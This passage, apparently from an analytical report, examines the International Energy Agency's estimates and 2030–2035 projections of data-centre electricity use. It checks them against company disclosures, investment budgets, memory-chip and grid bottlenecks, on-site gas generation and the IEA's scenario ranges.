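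De Vries-Gao ranked the four large companies on transparency alone. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft came next, close together, and Amazon was last because it published the fewest measures and no total for electricity use. De Vries-Gao called Microsoft's new figures for individual locations "a significant improvement in transparency".

Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, said that all companies building data centres should disclose their environmental footprints, and that Amazon would like a single standard. A standard could make the figures easier to compare, but Amazon could publish its total electricity use without waiting for one.

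Boris Gamazaychikov, a co-founder of the advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, said companies were reluctant to share information with rivals and were also cautious because they were publicly traded. He did not expect new regulation soon and thought pressure from business customers was more likely to change their behaviour.

Employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the peer reviewers of the IEA's 2026 report, but the agency still had no reported electricity figures from these companies for 2025.

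Company reports would need to separate owned from leased data centres to be useful for checking the IEA's estimate. When Microsoft rents space in another company's building, both companies could report the same electricity, and anyone adding up the reports would count it twice. Separate figures for computing equipment and cooling would also help, because they would show which part of the IEA's model was wrong if the totals disagreed.

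### How large an error is still possible

Company reports give a fairly firm lower limit for growth in 2025. Google, Microsoft and Meta together used 25 TWh more electricity than in 2024, equal to 6% of the IEA's total for world data-centre use in 2024. Including Amazon raises the increase to between 32 and 42 TWh, or 8% to 10%. World growth could have been smaller than these companies' increase only if the combined use of all other operators fell.

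In the Headwinds Case, the slowest of the IEA's alternative projections, data centres worldwide would have added only about 34 to 42 TWh in 2025. The four companies alone added roughly that much, which is also evidence against that projection.

The upper limit is less certain. If all other hyperscale and colocation operators had grown as fast as the four large companies, the total for 2025 would have been about 510 to 515 TWh, and growth would have been 23% to 24% instead of 17%. That is unlikely, given the IEA's evidence of cancelled projects in China and slower expansion in Europe. But growth of around 20%, which would put the total at about 500 TWh, is consistent with the company reports and with US electricity demand.

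An error that affects every year is harder to detect. Even with the higher estimate for Amazon, the four companies account for only 40% of the 485 TWh. The other 60%, about 290 TWh, was used by operators that these reports do not cover. If the IEA's estimate for them were wrong by 17% in either direction, the world total would be wrong by about 10%, or 49 TWh. Neither the company reports nor national demand growth can rule out an error of that size.

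## Why record investment did not raise the 2030 projection

Technology companies' spending on data centres is growing far faster than the IEA expects the centres' electricity use to grow. The IEA puts the capital expenditure of five companies, apparently Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, at more than $400 billion in 2025 and about $715 billion in 2026, a rise of 75%. Together they now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

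Governments are encouraging construction too. By late 2025 at least 37 US states offered tax incentives for data centres, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

The IEA kept its Base Case projection for 2030 at about 945 TWh because it expects equipment shortages, slow grid connections, local opposition and limits on financing to restrict how quickly companies can turn investment into working data centres. It acknowledges that the investment boom and the growing list of planned projects "would appear to point to an upward revision".

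### How much capacity the money buys

The Base Case already requires record investment. The IEA estimates that it would cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year, with about a fifth going to power plants, grids and other energy equipment. The $715 billion that five companies plan to spend in 2026 is not much more than the Base Case requires. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the IEA's estimate covers every operator in the world.

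How much capacity the investment adds depends on the price per kilowatt. The IEA puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. At that price, $715 billion buys 14 to 18 GW. In the Base Case, installed IT capacity grows by an average of 18 GW a year to 2030, and by about 13 GW in 2026 if the percentage growth rate is constant.

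The 2025 figures imply a lower price. The five companies spent about $409 billion that year, while the world's installed IT capacity rose by 14 GW, or $29,000 for each kilowatt added. At that ratio, the $715 billion budgeted for 2026 would add 24 GW, well above the projected path. The ratio is crude, because other companies also spent and some new equipment replaced old. Still, it suggests the 2026 budgets fit the Base Case only if capacity has become more expensive.

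When factories can't produce more, extra money mostly raises prices, and there is good evidence that this has happened. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. The AI-chip forecasts that Smith and colleagues compared also suggest higher prices, since they show higher revenue and lower shipments, although the newer chips are also more powerful.

Some of the spending also takes years to affect electricity use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' budgets, quotes Google as saying that 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres and the rest on servers and networking. Meta is helping to pay for sites in Texas and Louisiana that it won't start leasing until 2028 and 2029. Such delays help explain why electricity use didn't jump in 2025, but they don't explain well why the 2030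 projection stayed the same, because most of what companies buy in 2026 should be running by 2030.

### Memory chips

Specialised AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor very quickly. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have more than 1,000 by 2027. A gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches to it produces less memory overall.

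In 2025 the main limit on the supply of AI chips was packaging, the final stage of production, in which a factory encloses the silicon in a casing that distributes power and carries away heat. Memory also became a limit in the second half of the year. Memory inventories fell from almost four months of supply in late 2024 to about three weeks by late 2025. A new chip factory takes around two years to bring into operation, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

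The conflict in the Middle East has also put chip production at risk. Chip factories use helium for cooling and to prevent contamination, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Chipmakers kept production going by using stockpiles and buying from other suppliers.

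Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. In the IEA's Base Case, companies add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030. It describes the two rates as "broadly in line".

But they refer to different years, and the wording about 2030 is ambiguous. It may mean that yearly additions reach 20 GW only in 2030. In that case, if additions grow in step with chip shipments, they would have been about 9 GW in 2025 and would be 11 GW in 2026 and 12 GW in 2027. The estimated growth of AI-focused sites in 2025 also implies roughly 9 GW of new servers. On this reading, memory makers could supply more than twice as many AI servers in 2026 and 2027 as the Base Case needs. If the agency instead means 20 GW in every year to 2030, they could supply only a quarter more than the Base Case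 needs.

The table gives a rough estimate of the 2030 total if companies installed AI servers as fast as the memory ceiling allows. The estimate assumes that all the servers are still running in 2030 and that each gigawatt uses 5.4 TWh a year including cooling, the Base Case average for computing equipment.

| AI servers added | 2030 total if Base Case additions rise gradually to 20 GW | 2030 total if Base Case additions are 20 GW every year |
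|---|---|---|
| 25 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, then as in the Base Case | 1,090 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| 25 GW a year from 2026 to 2030 | 1,220 TWh | 1,080 TWh |

All four totals are above 945 TWh, and the highest is close to the 1,264 TWh that the IEA gave for its Lift-Off Case in April 2025. The memory shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt very fast growth in the next two years, but it doesn't explain why the central figure for 2030 should stay at 945 TWh, which would require some other constraint on companies.

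The ceiling also doesn't limit how hard operators run the servers they already have, and it doesn't cover conventional servers, even though their memory competes for capacity at the same factories. It could fall without a drop in memory output, because the same amount of memory supports fewer gigawatts if each chip carries more of it but draws the same power.

### Will the memory shortage last?

Customers of the largest memory suppliers have had little relief since April. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, expects the shortage to continue through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

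SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, because they then accept higher prices and longer contracts. Its signed contracts are better evidence. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

By contrast, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears that spending on AI data centres will eventually leave chipmakers with too many factories. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

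Electricity use could grow quickly even during a long shortage, because factories can rapidly increase output and still make less than customers want. If SK Hynix is right, supply after 2027 could rise well above 25 GW a year and still fall short of demand. A glut could speed up growth in electricity use by making servers cheaper, but if it arose because companies had stopped buying them, electricity use would grow more slowly.

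### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

Energy equipment has longer waiting times than chips. The table uses the IEA's figures to show when a company would receive what it ordered or applied for in April 2026.

| Item | Waiting time | Available |
|---|---|---|
| New memory factory | about 2 years | 2028 |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Gas turbine | around 5 years | 2031 |
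| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |

Transformers change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the computing equipment. A data centre that takes two or three years to build could order them at the start and have them in time. The grid connection is a more serious obstacle, because in the slowest places an application made in 2026 would not add to electricity use in 2030. Most sites that will use electricity in 2030 must already have a connection, be well advanced in a queue, or be in a place where the wait is shorter.

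Limited grid capacity is a better reason than the shortage of memory chips for keeping the 2030 projection unchanged. The shortage limits growth mainly in 2026 and 2027, and new factories should ease it after that. Companies that buy the additional chips in 2028 will still need grid connections to run them.

The IEA's explanation doesn't include an estimate of how many gigawatts the world's grids could connect by 2030. Waiting times alone aren't enough to work this out, because a grid with a ten-year queue can still connect many large sites each year, and developers can choose places where the wait is short. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether grid delays would hold the total to 945 TWh rather than, say, 1,100 TWh.

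Some of the delays should also get shorter. Grid operators are introducing stricter tests of whether a project is ready, and some connect projects in the order they become ready rather than the order they applied. Others offer "non-firm" connections, which let a data centre start sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. The IEA expects these reforms to help but says progress will take time.

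### Why applications are a poor guide

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes unusually clear data on its queue of connection requests. In December 2024, large customers had applied to connect about 63 GW of demand, around three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue reached 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded on the grid is 85 GW.

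The Texas queue alone was twice the total capacity of the world's data centres in 2025, which was 114 GW. If data centres still made up three-quarters of the queue, and operators built them all and ran them at the world's average capacity factor, they would use about 725 TWh a year, more than three times what all US data centres used in 2025.

Much of this will never be built. A developer that doesn't know where it can get power soonest has a reason to apply in several places, and losing a place in the queue would set it back more than applying early. Even for real projects, developers often request more capacity than they will use. The IEA cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, which found that average demand was 75% of grid-connected capacity at the hyperscale sites it studied and 57% at smaller colocation sites.

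Power plants also add to the queue. In Texas, wind and solar projects totalling 225 GW were waiting to connect, and batteries were the largest single technology in the queue. The grid operator has to study whether the network can handle each large request and what upgrades it would require, so speculative applications can delay serious ones. Rapid growth in the queue can therefore indicate delays as well as demand.

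Lists of planned projects are somewhat more informative than applications, but they don't contradict the Base Case either. The IEA says installed capacity would "at least double" if developers completed every commercial project planned at the beginning of 2026. The Base Case already projects that installed IT capacity will slightly more than double by 2030, from 82 to 174 GW.

Local opposition will stop some of these projects. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States with an estimated investment of $98 billion. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that investment would pay for 2 to 2.5 GW. At the same pace, opposition would block or delay 8 to 10 GW in a year, around half of what the Base Case adds worldwide each year.

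That comparison probably overstates the effect. A delayed project may still open, and a developer that one town turns away can try another. The figure also covers only one quarter, well before the IEA reaffirmed its projection. But opposition could have a wider effect if it leads states to withdraw tax exemptions, which would make projects more expensive even where residents accept them.

### Debt and investors

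The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. The IEA expected capital expenditure to absorb almost all of that cash in 2026. AI companies that normally have plenty of cash had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

Companies that borrow depend on what investors think of AI, and investors became more cautious in late 2025. The combined market value of the three companies the IEA defines as "neo-clouds" (Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius) more than doubled between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. The hyperscalers' market value stopped growing, but that of companies making memory and other chips kept rising, which fits the view that chip supply had become the main constraint.

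Even so, companies have increased their budgets since then. The table shows the capital expenditure that four of them planned for calendar 2026, as compiled by Fitzgerald.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

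These four companies now plan to spend more than the $715 billion that the IEA reported for a larger group. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

The four companies are showing financial strain. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its results, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

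So far, though, this has not made them spend less. Microsoft was the only company in the table to lower its plan in October, and it cut its July figure of $175 billion by only 3%. It did so because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Chittum notes that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply". This is an example of the mechanism the IEA describes, in which a company has money and customers but can't get data centres soon enough.

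The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. At the IEA's price for cutting-edge AI data centres, that would buy 20 to 25 GW, compared with the 15 or 16 GW of IT capacity that the Base Case would add in 2027 at a constant growth rate. If the four companies spent $1 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030, their total including 2026 would be about $4.7 trillion, more than the $3.9 trillion that the IEA estimates for the entire world.

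Not all of this money goes into data centres. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion. The $3.9 trillion figure also seems to come from the IEA's 2025 report, so it may not reflect the later rise in memory prices. Even so, the budgets were harder to reconcile with the Base Case by October than in April. The 2030 projection would hold only if capacity kept getting more expensive or spending fell back before the end of the decade.

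Spending could fall, because companies that depend on lenders can lose access to money quickly, and the IEA says the pace of construction will be sensitive to market sentiment. However, Google has already made $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. Commitments of this size make it harder to cut spending at short notice.

### Power plants at the data centre

Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with natural gas. The IEA counts more than 100 GW of planned on-site gas capacity, most of it in the United States, but its June 2026 slides put the US total at only 47 GW, with no explanation of the difference.

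Few of these plants exist yet. The IEA tracked 50 GW of them with satellite images and found that construction had not started on 75% of that capacity by February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. The completed share had stayed at around 5%. The largest data centre that has used on-site power as its main source, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection.

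On-site plants also need spare capacity. A gas turbine is available for 85% to 95% of the year, while data-centre operators typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time. A 1 GW data centre therefore needs roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to keep running while some are out of service, so the IEA expects the 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants that may exist in 2030 to supply only 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand.

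That would still be substantial, at 8% to 18% of the growth in global data-centre capacity in the Base Case. But the IEA also says that on-site projects could cover 6% to 13% of capacity growth in the United States, where most of them are. US data centres would need about 46 GW of extra capacity to reach their projected electricity use, and 6% to 13% of that is only 3 to 6 GW. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much capacity could bypass the grid this way.

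Cost is unlikely to stop developers from generating power on site. In the United States, on-site power from less reliable turbines costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for grid electricity in states such as Texas. For a data centre that draws 70% of its capacity on average, the extra cost over five years is $3,700 to $4,900 per kilowatt of capacity. That is about a tenth of what an AI data centre costs to build, and a developer might pay it to open a few years earlier.

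Turbine supply is a stronger limit. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, and US customers alone ordered around 54 GW in 2025. Only about 10% of those US orders were directly for data centres, which have to compete with utilities and buyers in other countries. Developers often prefer smaller turbines and engines, but the IEA doubts that on-site generation will be faster than a grid connection for data centres at scale.

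### A projection the IEA may not have recalculated

The world total and the regional increases to 2030 match in the two reports' annexes. The IEA describes its Base Case as a balance between strong momentum and real obstacles, but if it had recalculated the projection with higher investment and tighter bottlenecks, it would be surprising for their effects to cancel out almost exactly.

More likely, the agency looked at the new evidence, decided that the old projection was still reasonable and kept it. That is consistent with its statements that the 2025 framework "continues to provide a sound frame of reference" to 2030 and that AI-chip shipments in the Base Case grow in line with Omdia's 2026 projections. Because the model starts from shipment forecasts like these, higher investment would raise the projection only if the forecasts rose or the agency overrode them.

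Keeping a projection is reasonable after one year in which growth was close to the expected path. But in that case the bottlenecks are reasons for leaving the number unchanged, and the number was not derived from them.

The Berkeley researchers' projection for the United States in 2030 is 223 TWh above the IEA's Base Case, a difference that would take roughly 40 GW of additional computing equipment. Whether memory makers could support that much depends heavily on the shipment forecasts. Enough memory for 25 GW of equipment a year would suffice if shipments in the Base Case rise gradually to 20 GW a year, but not if they are already 20 GW every year. Even with the gradual rise, nearly all of the extra servers would have to go to the United States.

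Investors' doubts about AI profits are the main reason to expect less than 945 TWh. The evidence since April better supports a higher figure, because companies have increased their budgets and have so far reported only small delays. In November 2026 the IEA raised its 2030 projection to roughly 1,000 TWh in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

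## How the range of outcomes for 2030 and 2035 changed

The biggest revision in the IEA's April 2026 report was to the alternatives around its Base Case. The highest and lowest totals for 2030 were 175 TWh apart, down from 595 TWh a year earlier. The evidence doesn't support such a narrow range. Data centres' electricity use in 2030 would be above the range if it kept growing at its 2025 rate, and below it if growth fell back to its 2015–2024 average. In November 2026 the agency published a central figure close to the top of the April range.

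### What each case assumes

The four cases are what-if calculations, and the agency attaches no probability to any of them. Actual electricity use could therefore end up above Lift-Off or below Headwinds.

The Base Case follows the IT industry's shipment projections, and the other three change some of its assumptions.

The Lift-Off Case combines stronger AI adoption with faster construction. In the 2025 version, companies could build faster because supply chains were more resilient and operators were more flexible about where they built and how they got power. In the 2026 version, the IEA assumes bottlenecks ease "over time" as factories expand and grid reforms take effect.

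In the High Efficiency Case, companies save electricity by using smaller models for simple tasks, developers keep making models more efficient, and some AI work may move from data centres to phones and laptops.

In 2026, the IEA added high interest rates and trade restrictions to the Headwinds Case as possible causes of slower growth, alongside weak AI adoption.

In the 2025 version of the Headwinds Case, electricity use levels off after 2030 because more efficient equipment offsets most of the growth in computing. There is a precedent in the United States, where the IEA notes that data centres' electricity use almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, raising fears of runaway growth. Growth began to slow around 2007 as computing moved to larger, more efficient sites and hardware improved, even though demand for digital services was still booming.

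### The values in both reports

The table gives each case's total in TWh. The 2025 report's figures for 2035 are approximate.

| Case | 2030, as of April 2025 | 2030, as of April 2026 | 2035, as of April 2025 | 2035, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | about 700 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | about 970 | 1,013 |
| Base | 945 | 945 | about 1,200 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | more than 1,700 | 1,637 |
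| Highest minus lowest | 595 | 175 | about 1,000 | 695 |

The old range for 2030 ran from 29% below the Base Case to 34% above it. The new one runs from 12% below to 7% above. Expressed as constant demand, the difference between the highest and lowest cases has shrunk from 68 GW to 20 GW.

The range for 2035 narrowed much less, by about 30%.

### Lift-Off growth moves past 2030

In the 2025 report's Lift-Off Case, data centres' electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030. In the current version, use in 2030 is 2.4 times the 2024 level, or just over double the 2025 level.

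The new Lift-Off Case, which assumes much stronger demand for AI, has only 11 GW more installed IT capacity in 2030 than the Base Case (185 GW against 174 GW). That difference equals about seven months of additions at the Base Case's average rate.

The two cases diverge after 2030. From 2030 to 2035, electricity use grows by about 126 TWh a year in the new Lift-Off Case, compared with 50 TWh in the Base Case and roughly 90 TWh in the old Lift-Off Case. By 2035, it is almost as high as in the old Lift-Off Case, so the IEA has mostly moved the fast growth to several years later.

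It gives two reasons. The first is that physical constraints and local opposition limit how fast companies can build before 2030, but those constraints should ease later. The second is that AI's capabilities and the demand for AI are growing so quickly that electricity use could "surprise on the upside".

### Enterprise sites in the low cases

The 2026 annex also divides each case's total for 2030 by type of site, in TWh.

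| Type of site | 2025 estimate | Headwinds | High Efficiency | Base | Lift-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 200 | 275 | 390 | 378 | 404 |
| Colocation | 170 | 303 | 371 | 355 | 380 |
| Enterprise | 115 | 255 | 107 | 213 | 225 |
| All | 485 | 833 | 868 | 945 | 1,008 |

In the High Efficiency Case, data centres use 77 TWh less in 2030 than in the Base Case. Computing equipment accounts for 34 TWh of the saving, and cooling and other overhead for the rest. The entire net saving is at enterprise sites, while hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more than in the Base Case. The case therefore seems to depend heavily on firms closing their own server rooms and moving the work to more efficient data centres, along with the improvements in AI models that the IEA describes.

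The Headwinds figures are harder to explain. Enterprise sites use more electricity in this case than in any other, including Lift-Off. Their use would have to grow by 17% a year from 2025 to reach 255 TWh, about twice as fast as it grew in 2025, while hyperscale sites' use would grow by less than 7% a year. In a weak economy, some firms might put off moving to the cloud and keep their old servers running, which would slow the decline in enterprise sites' share but does little to explain why their electricity use would more than double.

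The low end of the range depends partly on how much electricity enterprise sites use. The Headwinds total for 2030 would be 791 TWh if they used only as much as in the Base Case, and about 750 TWh if their use kept growing at its 2025 rate.

### Was the Headwinds Case "largely unchanged"?

In the IEA's annex figures, the Headwinds Case total is a quarter higher for 2030 and about a third higher for 2035 than in the 2025 projections. Electricity use in that case now grows by 2.5% a year after 2030 instead of levelling off. The High Efficiency Case total for 2035 rose by only about 4%. The IEA describes both cases as "largely unchanged" from 2025, although they start to diverge from the Base Case "somewhat later". That is a reasonable description of the High Efficiency Case, but it does not fit the figures for the Headwinds Case.

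In the new version, the Headwinds Case separates from the Base Case later and then falls behind it more slowly. It is 112 TWh below the Base Case in 2030. If both old cases grew at constant rates, the gap between them reached that size in early 2027, about three years earlier. The new gap is 251 TWh in 2035, a size the old cases reached more than five years earlier. If the only change were a later separation, the delay would be the same in both years.

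A mistake in the annex may explain this, since its lowest value for 2035 conflicts with the range in the report's text. *The IEA Weighs in* also describes the scaling back of Lift-Off before 2030 as the only significant revision to the forecasts. If the text is right, the range narrowed mainly because its upper end fell.

The lower Lift-Off figure is more reliable than the new Headwinds figures, because both the text and the annex show the Lift-Off Case moving closer to the Base Case.

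### The growth rates behind the totals

The table converts the totals into yearly growth, starting from the estimate of 485 TWh for 2025, to make them easier to compare with past growth.

| Path from 2025 | Growth per year | Total in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds, April 2025 version | 6.6% | 669 |
| Average growth from 2015 to 2024 | 10% | 781 |
| Headwinds, April 2026 version | 11.4% | 833 |
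| Average growth over the five years to 2024 | 12% | 855 |
| High Efficiency, April 2026 version | 12.3% | 868 |
| Base | 14.3% | 945 |
| Lift-Off, April 2026 version | 15.8% | 1,008 |
| Growth in 2025 | 16.6% | 1,045 |
| Lift-Off, April 2025 version | 21.1% | 1,264 |

The new Lift-Off Case is meant to represent unusually strong growth, but it has electricity use growing more slowly than the IEA estimates it did in 2025. Five more years of growth at the 2025 rate would bring use to 1,045 TWh in 2030, or 1,063 TWh using the rounded rate of 17%. Both totals are higher than in the Lift-Off Case.

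The range also excludes some slow-growth outcomes. In the new Headwinds Case, electricity use grows almost as fast as it did in the five years to 2024, even though AI adoption disappoints and companies struggle to make money from AI. If growth returned to its 2015 to 2024 average, electricity use would be 781 TWh, or 52 TWh below the lowest case.

Continued growth at the 2025 rate would be difficult to achieve. Data centres' annual electricity use would have to rise by about 80 TWh in 2026 and almost 150 TWh in 2030, compared with 69 TWh in 2025. This illustration supports including 1,045 TWh in a high case for 2030, but it doesn't show that such a total is likely.

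### Do the IEA's reasons justify the new range?

The shortage of memory chips is a good reason to lower the high case for 2026 and 2027, but a weaker one for 2030. The expected memory supply would allow data centres to use a total of roughly 1,000 to 1,220 TWh in 2030, and the new Lift-Off Case is at the bottom of that range. Slow grid connections could keep the total lower, but the Lift-Off Case is meant to describe what happens if such obstacles ease.

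The 63 TWh gap between the Base and Lift-Off Cases is also small compared with other uncertainties. The Berkeley researchers' central projection for the United States alone is 223 TWh above the IEA's, which is more than the gap between the IEA's highest and lowest global cases. A lasting 10% error in the IEA's model would change the 2030 figure by about 95 TWh. None of the four cases allows for such an error, because they all start from the same 485 TWh.

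A few very large projects could have a similar effect. The Middle East had about 0.4 GW of installed data-centre capacity in 2025, and the Base Case projects 0.7 GW in 2030. Developers there have proposed almost 10 GW. The IEA warns that most projects of this size are at a very early stage, and the conflict in the region makes them riskier. But if developers built half of the proposed capacity and ran it at the region's usual capacity factor, it would use about 20 TWh a year, a third of the difference between the Base and Lift-Off Cases.

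The agency cites strong investment and the spread of AI agents in support of the low end. These are good reasons to expect fast growth in 2026 and 2027, and most of the servers companies buy in those years should still be running in 2030. They are weaker evidence of what happens afterwards.

A rough calculation shows that electricity use in 2030 depends heavily on growth after 2027. If use kept growing at the 2025 rate, it would reach 659 TWh in 2027. If growth then halved, to about 8% a year, the total would be close to 840 TWh in 2030, almost the same as in the new Headwinds Case. If companies instead stopped expanding after 2027 and only replaced old equipment, the total would stay near 659 TWh, slightly below the old Headwinds Case. The new Headwinds Case therefore represents a slowdown, and the IEA no longer has a case that represents a bust.

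That omission is odd, because the 2026 report emphasises financial risk more than the 2025 report did. Companies' greater dependence on lenders and shareholders should widen the range of outcomes.

The old range of 669 to 1,264 TWh still describes the uncertainty about 2030 better than the new one. The top of that range now looks hard to reach because it would take growth of 21% a year, but a total of 1,100 or 1,200 TWh is plausible. A total below 700 TWh would also still be possible after two more years of rapid growth.

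### The November 2026 outlook

The agency's higher projection for 2030, the roughly 1,000 TWh that Euronews reported on 19 November, comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

A projection of exactly 1,000 TWh would be 55 TWh, or about 6%, above the Base Case and almost nine-tenths of the way to the April Lift-Off Case. But "roughly 1,000" may be rounded. If the exact number is between 975 and 1,025 TWh, the central projection has moved at least halfway to the Lift-Off Case and perhaps slightly past it. A journalist could even have rounded 950 TWh up to 1,000, in which case hardly anything has changed. The agency itself usually writes "around 950" for that number, so a real increase is more likely.

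The new total also depends on the starting point. If the estimate for 2025 is still 485 TWh, reaching 1,000 TWh requires growth of 15.6% a year, compared with 14.3% in the Base Case. If the agency has raised its 2025 estimate to about 513 TWh, the higher base could explain the whole increase, with no change in the expected growth rate. A revision that large would be near the upper end of what is plausible given company reports and US electricity demand. A smaller one would explain part of the increase.

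Other figures from the outlook suggest a modest update. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030. The April figure was $3.9 trillion. The agency puts investment in 2025 at $565 billion.

According to the same article, about three-quarters of the expected growth will go to data centres for training and running AI. The article gives this share directly after the investment figures, so it may refer to money rather than electricity. In the April Base Case, AI-focused sites accounted for about two-thirds to 70% of the growth in electricity use from 2025 to 2030. If the new share refers to electricity, these sites would add around 385 TWh by 2030, about 60 to 75 TWh more than in April, which would account for the entire increase in the total since then.

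Construction of large AI sites seems to have sped up. In April the agency's satellite tracking showed that the capacity of such sites had more than tripled in 18 months, or roughly doubled every year. 金融界 reports that the agency now tracks 93 sites and found a tenfold increase in two years, or more than a tripling every year. The two figures may cover different sites, but faster construction could plausibly explain a higher projection.

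### Can the two projections be compared?

The Stated Policies Scenario and the Base Case serve different purposes. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, explains that the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. It does not assume that governments will meet their pledges. A separate Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that are already law. These distinctions matter a great deal for coal plants and electric cars, but probably less for data centres, whose electricity use in the IEA's model depends mainly on how many servers manufacturers ship.

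The data-centre figures should be roughly comparable because both are central projections by the same agency. The new figure is close to that of the Lift-Off Case, which assumes, among other things, stronger AI adoption than the agency considers most likely. This doesn't show that the Lift-Off Case is coming true, because a central projection can reach the same total if newer data show more servers.

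A general rise in the outlook's energy projections is an unlikely explanation. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the energy shock from the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. An extra 55 TWh would hardly show in those scenarios, since it is only about 0.2% of projected world electricity use in 2030.

Revisions of this size are ordinary. According to Latitude Media's *IEA*, an earlier edition of the outlook raised its central projection of total electricity demand by 6%, or 2,200 TWh, in a single year. Lift-Off is 7% above the Base Case, so one such revision could cover almost all of that gap.

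### The January 2024 forecast for 2026

An older forecast gives some idea of how far off such projections can be. In *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, the IEA estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies had used about 460 TWh in 2022. It forecast that they would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800 TWh. News reports often quoted only the top of the range, warning that demand could exceed 1,000 TWh.

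If growth is constant, the April 2026 Base Case implies about 554 TWh for 2026, almost 250 TWh less than the 2024 forecast. Much of the gap is there because the 2024 forecast included about 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies, which the later reports leave out.

The starting point also changed. The IEA's earlier estimate for 2022 was 350 TWh, excluding about 110 TWh for cryptocurrencies. Its later estimate of 360 TWh for 2023 implies only about 320 TWh for 2022, if use grew by 12% between the two years. The table shows how much each difference contributes.

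| Reason for the gap | Approximate size (TWh) |
|---|---|
| The 2024 forecast included cryptocurrencies | 160 |
| The agency later lowered its estimate of past use | 55 |
| Growth from 2022 to 2026 is slower than forecast | 30 |
| Total | 245 |

The difference in scope therefore explains about two-thirds of the gap, and the revised starting point explains more than a fifth. The agency's growth forecast was fairly good. It expected data centres' electricity use, excluding cryptocurrencies, to rise by about 83% in four years, and the later figures imply a rise of about 73%.

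Adding 160 TWh for cryptocurrencies to the 554 TWh allows a like-for-like comparison with the forecast. The total, about 714 TWh, is below the central figure but well inside the range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. That range was wide enough to include the total despite a large revision to past data. It was for less than three years ahead and its width was more than half of the central figure, whereas the April 2026 range is for almost five years ahead and its width is less than a fifth of the central figure.
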